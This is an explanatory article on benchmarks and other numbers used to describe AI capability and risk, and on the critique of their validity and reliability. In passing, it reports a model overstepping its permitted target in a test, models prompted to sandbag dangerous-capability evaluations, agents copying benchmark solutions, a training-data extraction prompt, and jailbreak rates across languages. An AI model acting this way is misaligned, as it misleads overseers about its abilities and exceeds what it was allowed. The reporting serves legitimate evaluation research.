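# Measuring AI capability and risk in numbers, and the critique of it

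## How AI capability and risk are turned into numbers

Developers, researchers and governments increasingly describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in numbers. Some numbers concern capability, or what a system can do, such as the share of programming tasks it completes or its place in a ranking. Others concern risk, such as the expected damage from misuse or the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe. Companies advertise with these figures, and legislators have begun to rely on them. Critics most often complain that many of the figures do not measure what their names suggest.

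Most people meet the numbers when a company launches a new model. On 9 November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one language model: Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claimed improvements "in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision", and the company published a table of scores to go with the claim. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines in that comparison, with one of the two new models ahead on 13. Four of the scores from the launch, as Franzen and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gave them, were these:

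| Test | Kind of task | New Claude model | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes fit to merge into a real open-source project | 49.1% (Fable) | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 69.9% (Fable) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% (Fable) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research workflows | 74.6% (Mythos) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

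A reader may conclude that the new models did better than two rivals on most of these tests, at the settings the companies used. Broader conclusions are risky. Anthropic chose the tests, and Carbon had no score on several of them. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at the Xhigh effort setting and Carbon at Medium. On one cybersecurity test, the companies used different sets of tasks, as Anthropic noted in its technical documentation.

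The table can be accurate and still not support the much larger conclusions that people draw at a launch. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and no line in either company's table measures that.

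### From an ability to a percentage

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system, including probing by experts and trials with human users. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The construct is the abstract property testers want to measure, such as reasoning or safety. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so testers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it.

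The first step in measuring an AI capability is choosing which ability to test. For FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark behind the 49.1% score, the software company Cognition chose the ability to produce a code change good enough for a real open-source project to accept. This is a higher standard than code that runs, but it covers much less than software engineering, which also includes working out what to build. In the press, Franzen cited the score as evidence about "coding", which is broader than the ability Cognition chose.

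The next step is choosing the tasks, and reasonable people choose differently. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields where it expects the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology. It deliberately left out government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to pick fields by their share of the economy, as they say rival benchmarks do. Their reasoning makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a labour ministry would probably want government work included.

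Then someone writes the scoring rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes several quite different rules used in OpenAI's launch of two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a submission with even one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero however good the rest is. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

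The five-attempt rule can produce a score well below a model's single-try accuracy. If Astra has probability *p* of answering a given question correctly on one try, its chance of getting that question right five times running is *p*⁵. If every question were equally hard, a score of 62.5% under this rule would imply *p* ≈ 0.91, or about 91% accuracy on a single try. If Astra instead always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its single-try accuracy would also be 62.5%. The same performance could therefore be reported as 62.5% or as anything up to 91%, depending on a scoring rule that few readers will look up. A firm that needs the same answer every time should prefer the strict rule, while a researcher who checks every output might care more about the lenient one.

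A tester also has to choose the setting at which to run the model. Fable's 49.1% comes from the Xhigh setting. Franzen reports from Anthropic's documentation that at the highest setting, Max, the average cost rose to $44.70 a task and the score fell, while at the lower High setting a task cost $6.72. The tester must also choose the harness, the software around a model that lets it open files and use tools.

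Evaluators then average the results. A simple average gives a trivial task the same weight as a very hard one. The score also depends on which tasks are included. OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam. Astra's average covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the set, so Fable's average over all 122 could lie anywhere in a range 7.4 points wide, which is wider than the advertised gap. Only an extreme result on the nine would close the gap, so Astra may well be ahead, but reporting its lead to a tenth of a point suggests more certainty than the comparison supports.

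Companies and lawmakers use published scores of this kind in their rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, groups its evaluations by the threshold they inform in the company's safety policy, with separate groups, for example, for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. OpenAI found, in a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that Astra, but not Sol, met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The European Union's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. People must still decide which scores count as evidence and where to set the thresholds, because neither can be derived from the scores themselves.

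### Capability, risk and what is acceptable

Five kinds of number matter most in these debates. The 49.1% is a benchmark score, a model's average mark on a fixed set of tasks. A time horizon measures capability in human working time. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length means the time a skilled person would need. A composite index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the company's index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Gemini 4 Carbon behind them at 60 points.

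The other two kinds of number are about harm. A modelled risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If analysts put the chance of some attack at 1 in 1,000 a year and the damage at $5 billion, the modelled risk is $5 million a year. A subjective probability of catastrophe is a person's stated degree of belief that, for instance, AI will cause human extinction. This number rests entirely on judgement, because there are no past cases to count or tasks to mark.

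All five support descriptive claims about what a model does or what is likely to happen. Whether that is acceptable is a normative question, which people can't answer from measurements alone. At the September launch, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Whether 0% on this one test is low enough for a public release, or whether 2% would have been too high, depends on how bad an overstep would be and what people stand to gain from the model.

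In practice, people confuse measurements with judgments about what to do, because a label like "Critical" reports a result but sounds like a verdict. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. People can agree on every score in the document and still disagree about whether that decision was right.

### How the critique grew

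Criticism of benchmarks predates the present models. In 2021 Liao and colleagues surveyed fields from computer vision to recommender systems and found "surprisingly consistent critique" in all of them. The widest collection so far is *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, writing in their own names. It covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks. The researchers started from well-cited papers and followed the citations in both directions. Almost 55% of the publications they found appeared in 2023 or later. The number of benchmarks was growing too. In a survey of AI safety benchmarks that they cite, roughly 46% dated from 2023.

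Eriksson and colleagues sort the criticism into nine overlapping kinds of flaw, several of which concern the test itself. Benchmark makers often document poorly how they collected and labelled their data, and a model can then score well for a reason nobody intended. In one study, a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Many benchmarks also have weak construct validity, meaning the score does not reflect the property it is named after. Benchmarks carry their makers' cultural assumptions, and they can miss what users need. One study compared benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted and found none for the tasks they most urgently wanted help with. The range of benchmarks is also narrow, since most cover text, and safety benchmarks almost always cover English text.

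The remaining flaws have more to do with the circumstances in which tests are made and used. Companies use scores for marketing, which gives them little reason to look hard for weaknesses. Developers can game a benchmark once its score becomes a target. Some benchmarks become standard because they are widely cited, whatever their quality. Models improve so fast that tests reach saturation, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. Tests also cover only the dangers their makers have thought of. In 2023 researchers found that telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data, a weakness that existing safety tests had not caught.

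The review was designed to collect criticism and by default excluded papers that propose new benchmarks, so it cannot show what share of benchmarks has any given flaw. It includes a caveat that some of the newer concerns have fewer sources behind them. It also stops at the end of 2024, and many tests in the 2026 launch tables give a model long assignments with real files instead of exam questions. Readers therefore have to check which of the nine flaws each new test still has.

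Some of the flaws raise scores and others lower them, which is one reason some critics think the numbers exaggerate the danger from AI and others think they understate it. A model scores too high if test questions leaked into its training data, and too low if its developer made it underperform on purpose, perhaps to avoid regulation. Researchers have shown that they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. Eriksson and colleagues take neither side, but conclude that benchmarking is "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances that policy makers want. They call for standard ways to judge which benchmarks to trust.

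### The case for numbers

At a product launch, the usual alternative to a score is a testimonial. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 included an engineer's report that the model had finished in a few days projects his team had spent weeks on with other models. He may be right, but Anthropic selected the testimonial, nobody outside the team can repeat the experience, and it can't be compared with another engineer's opinion of a rival model. A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring rule in advance, so someone with no stake in the result can test both models in the same way. It is also fairly cheap, and developers can run it repeatedly while building a model.

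Measurement can turn a developer's general claim into a disagreement that further testing could settle, as the launch of GPT-6.2 shows. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better coding, among other gains. Artificial Analysis ran the models on its own coding index and found Astra level with its predecessor and Sol three points below its own. It traced Sol's loss to a 14-point drop on one component, a question-answering test, because Sol was more likely than the older model to leave out key facts. Kan and colleagues ranked Astra first overall on GDPx but still called it bad at software engineering. These results do not prove OpenAI wrong, since the index reflects one harness and one effort setting, and OpenAI may have had other improvements in mind, such as cleaner code.

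Measurements can also correct beliefs based on other measurements. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor, prominent critics of AI benchmarks, tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved problems in the easy category that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but none that appeared later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers. This result gave people a specific reason to doubt that GPT-4's old scores proved programming skill.

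All this depends on outsiders being able to repeat a test, which they often cannot do. Reuel and colleagues, in a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

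## Whether a test measures the ability it is named after

If outsiders could rerun every benchmark and always got the same scores, they would have shown that the benchmarks are reliable, meaning that they give the same result when repeated. They would not have shown construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct the test is named after. If a teacher gave one class the same spelling test twice, the pupils would probably rank in nearly the same order both times. If she relabelled it a mathematics test, it would be just as reliable, but a high mark would be poor evidence of mathematical ability.

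AI benchmarks are not always reliable either. The research organisation Epoch AI found that one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on how testers configured the run, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Such a score partly measures the configuration, so poor reliability also limits validity.

Psychologists developed ways to check the validity of tests for properties such as personality. Tests of the same property should agree, which is called convergent validity. Tests of different properties should give different results, which is called discriminant validity. A new anxiety questionnaire should agree with older ones, but if it agrees just as closely with vocabulary tests, it may be measuring how well people read the questions. Tests can also agree because they share a format, such as multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists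 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed measuring each property by several methods, so that researchers could see whether the property or the method produced the agreement.

In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues judge validity separately for each claim based on a score. A good score on a school arithmetic test is strong evidence that a model can do school arithmetic, weaker evidence that it reasons well, and hardly any evidence that it could run an accounts department.

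### The argument and its premises

Critics of benchmarks usually argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the tasks represent that ability. They say that for many benchmarks, nobody has shown this, so many claims people draw from scores are unsupported.

The first premise would be safer if it required a test's tasks either to sample the ability or to have a demonstrated connection with it. Tasks that look nothing like an ability can still predict it, as a vocabulary test may predict school marks without containing any history or chemistry. But a test maker can rely on that prediction only if someone has checked it.

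The conclusion is also limited, because an unsupported claim can still be true. A model with a high score on a badly made reasoning test may reason extremely well, even though the score is weak evidence that it does.

The best-known statement of the objection to "general" benchmarks is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. The title alludes to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. They criticized benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language. Every dataset is finite, and somebody chose its contents for particular reasons. Nobody can list what belongs in "everything", so nobody can draw a representative sample of it, however carefully they choose, and a bigger general benchmark would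 have the same fault.

Later researchers can also claim more for a test than its creators did. The makers of MMLU-Pro, an updated version of the large multiple-choice exam MMLU, described the original and two other tests as measures of general intelligence, although their creators had not claimed this. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. It advises policymakers to ask what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match.

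### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence for the second premise, the factual claim that for many benchmarks nobody has shown the tasks to be representative. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers picked the final 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, one reviewer answered a list of questions about what the benchmark measured, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

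Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Contested definitions account for about 37% of all 445 benchmarks, although Bean and colleagues later quote the 47.8% as if it applied to every benchmark.

Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easy to get, a practice called convenience sampling. They relied on it entirely in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Such questions may not represent the full ability being tested. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that people can handle by hand. A model's score on those problems would not predict how accurately it calculates with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty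 estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and the rest offered none. This is the most direct support for the premise, with some allowances. Other researchers may have supplied the missing evidence later, and the evidence a paper does offer can be weak. When two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

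The review also covers only peer-reviewed conference papers up to 2024. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that company blog posts and press releases have largely replaced that literature in defining the state of the art. The review leaves out most tests that companies build and publish themselves, which could be better or worse than the ones it covers.

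Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that, for example by checking separately whether models can follow the required answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. Explain the limitations of any questions that come from older datasets.
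5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for the reason the test is meant to detect.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

The reviewers apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and find it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. GSM8K's creators had also presented it as a test of informal reasoning, and they attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A low score could come from weakness in either, so the reviewers recommend measuring the two separately before drawing conclusions about logical reasoning.

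When the Oxford Internet Institute announced the review, it stressed that the researchers think such problems can be fixed. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, has a similar view, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The problem Raji and colleagues raise is harder to fix, at least in tests meant to measure general ability.

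### A bias test that depends on careful reading

A benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to measure even when its answer key is correct. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) contains multiple-choice questions about short passages, which often leave out the information needed to answer. One question asks who is strong, but the passage mentions only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be following a stereotype about men.

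Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, considers this logic badly flawed, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. A biased model that recognises the trick will choose the neutral option and pass, while an unbiased model that misreads the question will pick one of the two names and fail. In both cases the score depends on reading comprehension and has little to do with bias.

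An unbiased system should decline to guess on these questions, so BBQ accuracy is a fair measure of one narrow behaviour. But people cite the score as evidence about bias in general, and a model that handles trick questions well might still write warmer job references for men. BBQ also has a second score, which reflects whether wrong answers lean towards the stereotype. It would be fairer to the confused but unbiased model, but companies report it less often. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

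The press report drew on this paper and one other, and said the researchers would present both at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco in October 2026. TecnoAndroid credited the work to Stanford, and Koyejo is an author of both papers, but Meera Desai, this paper's lead author, is at the University of Michigan.

### How 56 benchmarks rank the same models

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because of saturated scores or formatting trouble, which left 48. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one's makers said it measured, then compared the models' rankings on each pair of benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Valid tests of one concept should correlate strongly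 with each other and less strongly with tests of other concepts.

The safety benchmarks often ranked models differently from one another. Even among the bias tests, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly almost regardless of what they were supposed to measure. For example, the rankings from reasoning tests were much like those from knowledge tests.

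The answers to individual questions supported the same conclusion. The researchers fitted one statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability across two benchmarks, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two models predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Allowing separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.011 when a knowledge test was paired with a reasoning test, but by 0.062 when a refusal test was paired with an over-refusal test, which checks whether AI systems turn down harmless requests. This suggests that over-refusal tests capture something refusal tests miss, as researchers intended when they invented them.

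Campbell and Fiske's worry that the test method affects scores turned out to be justified. Gender-bias and racial-bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender-bias scores from different benchmarks did. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

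BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). So BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests, as Koyejo's argument predicts. The researchers found a similar result for DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks a model to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender and education. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to score lower on this benchmark, probably because models that know more about real inequality make guesses that differ more between groups, which the benchmark counts as unfairness.

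BBQ accuracy may reflect general ability rather than reasoning, because better models tend to do better on many tests at once and the researchers did not remove that common factor. The other bias benchmarks are also a weak standard for judging BBQ, because they agree so poorly with one another. Bias may be several different things, and Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak correlations between safety tests as proof that the tests are badly built. But neither the influence of general ability nor the existence of several kinds of bias would support treating BBQ accuracy as a measurement of bias.

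The other conference paper, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concerns the jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards. A high rate in Swahili could mean that the safeguards are weak there, or that someone translated the requests badly. The researchers tried to separate such causes with this equation:

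P(safe response) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, which describes the AI model, θ is the model's general robustness and δ adjusts that for the language. In the second, which describes the request, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the general effect of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this particular request has in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

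Safeguards weaken in translation for some models, but of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested in ten languages, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. A single overall jailbreak rate would have hidden these differences. TecnoAndroid told its readers that safeguards weaken in translation because models see less training text in other languages, which doesn't account for those 22 configurations. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though severe mistranslations accounted for some of the extreme cases.

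### Coding tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks seem more reliable, because running a program shows whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard one, consisted of 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, a model received a description of a bug or missing feature and wrote a fix, and the benchmark then ran tests that the model had not seen. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after trying to remove faulty problems from an earlier version, and stopped using it in February 2026.

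OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests demanded one particular way of writing the code, and others checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. A model could therefore fail because it wrote bad code or because it did not guess an unstated requirement. The benchmark was also contaminated, because leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

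The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. For its audit, OpenAI had selected problems that models failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, but did not establish how many of the other 362 are flawed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. In one task, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The auditors disagreed about what counted as broken. AI agents, with a human researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while five software developers found 249.

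Meanwhile, the best models' scores on the same 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, but even by the lower count 27.4% are broken, so the model must have passed some broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so shallow that incomplete solutions passed.

The software researcher Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. This would deal with bad marking, but Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* raises the more basic question of what a benchmark without such faults would measure. A perfect SWE-bench would show how well models change existing open-source projects, which is only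 part of software engineering, and the same limit applies to FrontierCode.

### Grading the benchmarks themselves

Auditing problems one at a time takes a lot of expert work. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, instead graded 26 well-known benchmarks from their public documentation, using a scheme called BenchRisk. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. Precautions earn points by lowering either number. For example, if developers can run a test as often as they like, the severity is 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, which earns 0.56 points.

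The researchers converted the points into scores out of 100 on five dimensions. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, had the highest average, 74, and no other benchmark averaged above 61. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against defining their task too broadly to cover properly, a fault close to the one Raji and colleagues described.

BBQ did fairly well on validity and reliability, scoring 81 for consistency, the dimension nearest to reliability in the ordinary sense, and 66 for correctness, the seventh-best mark. These scores seem to conflict with Desai and colleagues' result because the two teams looked at different things. BenchRisk's graders checked whether the makers had taken sensible precautions, and a carefully made test can still rank models by the wrong property.

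BenchRisk's scores also need caution, because they are based on expert guesses about severity and likelihood. When five of the researchers graded BBQ separately, their agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team also includes people who helped make AILuminate and BBQ.

### A compass or a certificate

Koyejo both defends and criticizes benchmarks. In the essay *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks are talking about different uses of the same number. Researchers use a score as a compass, to see whether their work is heading in the right direction. Critics attack its use as a certificate that a system is ready for some purpose. A compass only has to rank models correctly, but for a certificate, the level of the score has to be meaningful. A bad compass leads a developer to waste some training, while a bad certificate can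 expose people who had no part in the measurement to an unready system.

His main evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the benchmark that Raji and colleagues later criticised. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

Benchmarks can be useful for comparing models even when their scores are inaccurate. If every model faces the same unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, all the scores may be too low while the order is still right. This also helps explain the findings of an interview study by Hardy and colleagues, which Koyejo cites. All the practitioners who used benchmarks used them to compare models, but those in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

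It is a weaker answer to Desai and colleagues, because their main findings are about rankings. A developer who used BBQ accuracy to guide development could follow a stable ranking and end up with models that read more carefully but are just as biased. The damage is smaller for capability tests. If reasoning and knowledge tests rank models alike, a developer who wants a better model overall can use either, but can't tell from them which ability has improved.

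Rankings can also change with the choice of test. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records instead of working them out. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, at 73. At most one of the two rankings can be right about which agent is better at coding, and the new one may also be wrong.

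Koyejo concedes much of this. He treats the ImageNet result as proof that a ranking can hold on a new test, and says that anyone who relies on a benchmark's ranking needs evidence for that benchmark. He also warns against moving a number from one use to the other without new evidence, which companies such as OpenAI do. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track its models' progress, and tracking the same coding abilities is also part of its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that informs its release decisions.

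Certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo thinks people mostly do not yet know how to build them for open-ended AI systems. Such a certificate would have to predict how a system behaves where people use it. Correlations between benchmarks cannot show that it does, however many models researchers include, because they only compare tests with other tests.

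## What the units and error bars of a capability score mean

A certificate has to rest on a score whose level means something. Most capability scores are percentages of tasks solved. Such a percentage is an exact measure of how many of the test's tasks a model solved, but not of the model's distance from human level, although people also read it that way. Even on a valid test where skilled people score 100%, a model that scores 50% is not necessarily halfway to human level.

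### Why half marks are not half the ability

The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in 1946 that the arithmetic people can do with a measurement depends on its type of scale. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which every step is the same size but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Metres form a ratio scale, with equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. Calling a model halfway to human level requires a scale with at least equal steps and an agreed starting point.

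Equal steps in a percentage of tasks solved need not be equal steps in ability. Suppose model A can solve half of all easy tasks, model B can solve all the easy ones, and model C can solve the hard ones as well. Their scores depend on how many tasks of each kind the test maker includes:

| Model | 80 easy tasks, 20 hard | 20 easy tasks, 80 hard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 100% | 100% |

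Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C on the first test and one-eighth of it on the second. Since the models are the same, the difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks. The ranking depends less on the mix, but only because the same tasks are hard for all three models. If C solved every hard task and failed every easy one, it would come last on the first test and first on the second.

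The useful range of scores on a real test can also be narrower than 0 to 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, random guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores of successive OpenAI models: 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-3 scored 11.5 points higher than GPT-2, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4. The later models had almost no room left to improve on this test, so we can't conclude from these gains that the earlier improvement was three times as large.

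### Chance and test set-up

A percentage also has a margin of error. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of about 5.6 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

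Suppose another model scores 84% on the same 198 questions, a lead of eight questions. That lead is stronger evidence of a real difference if the two models disagree on fewer questions. If the leader got 14 questions right that the other missed, and missed six that the other got right, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. If the leader got eight right that the other missed, and the other got none right that the leader missed, the chance is about one in 128. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a launch table, which gives only the two percentages.

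The formula gives too small a margin when the questions are not a random sample, as in the many benchmarks built by convenience sampling. It also leaves out the effect of the test set-up. Epoch AI found that the choice of test software, or harness, greatly affects scores, especially for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores can also depend on which company hosts an openly available model, because the model loses marks if the host cuts long answers short or returns errors. Testers can't shrink these differences by adding questions.

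### Ability in units of human time

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tried to measure AI capability in a unit people already understand, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains its appeal. Benchmarks saturate quickly, and scores on a replacement can't be compared with scores on the original, so progress can't be tracked over a long period. Human working time puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

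The researchers began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems in machine learning that METR rates at eight hours each. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics processor.

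METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours. Failed attempts don't count, although people failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

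Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β[log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*])

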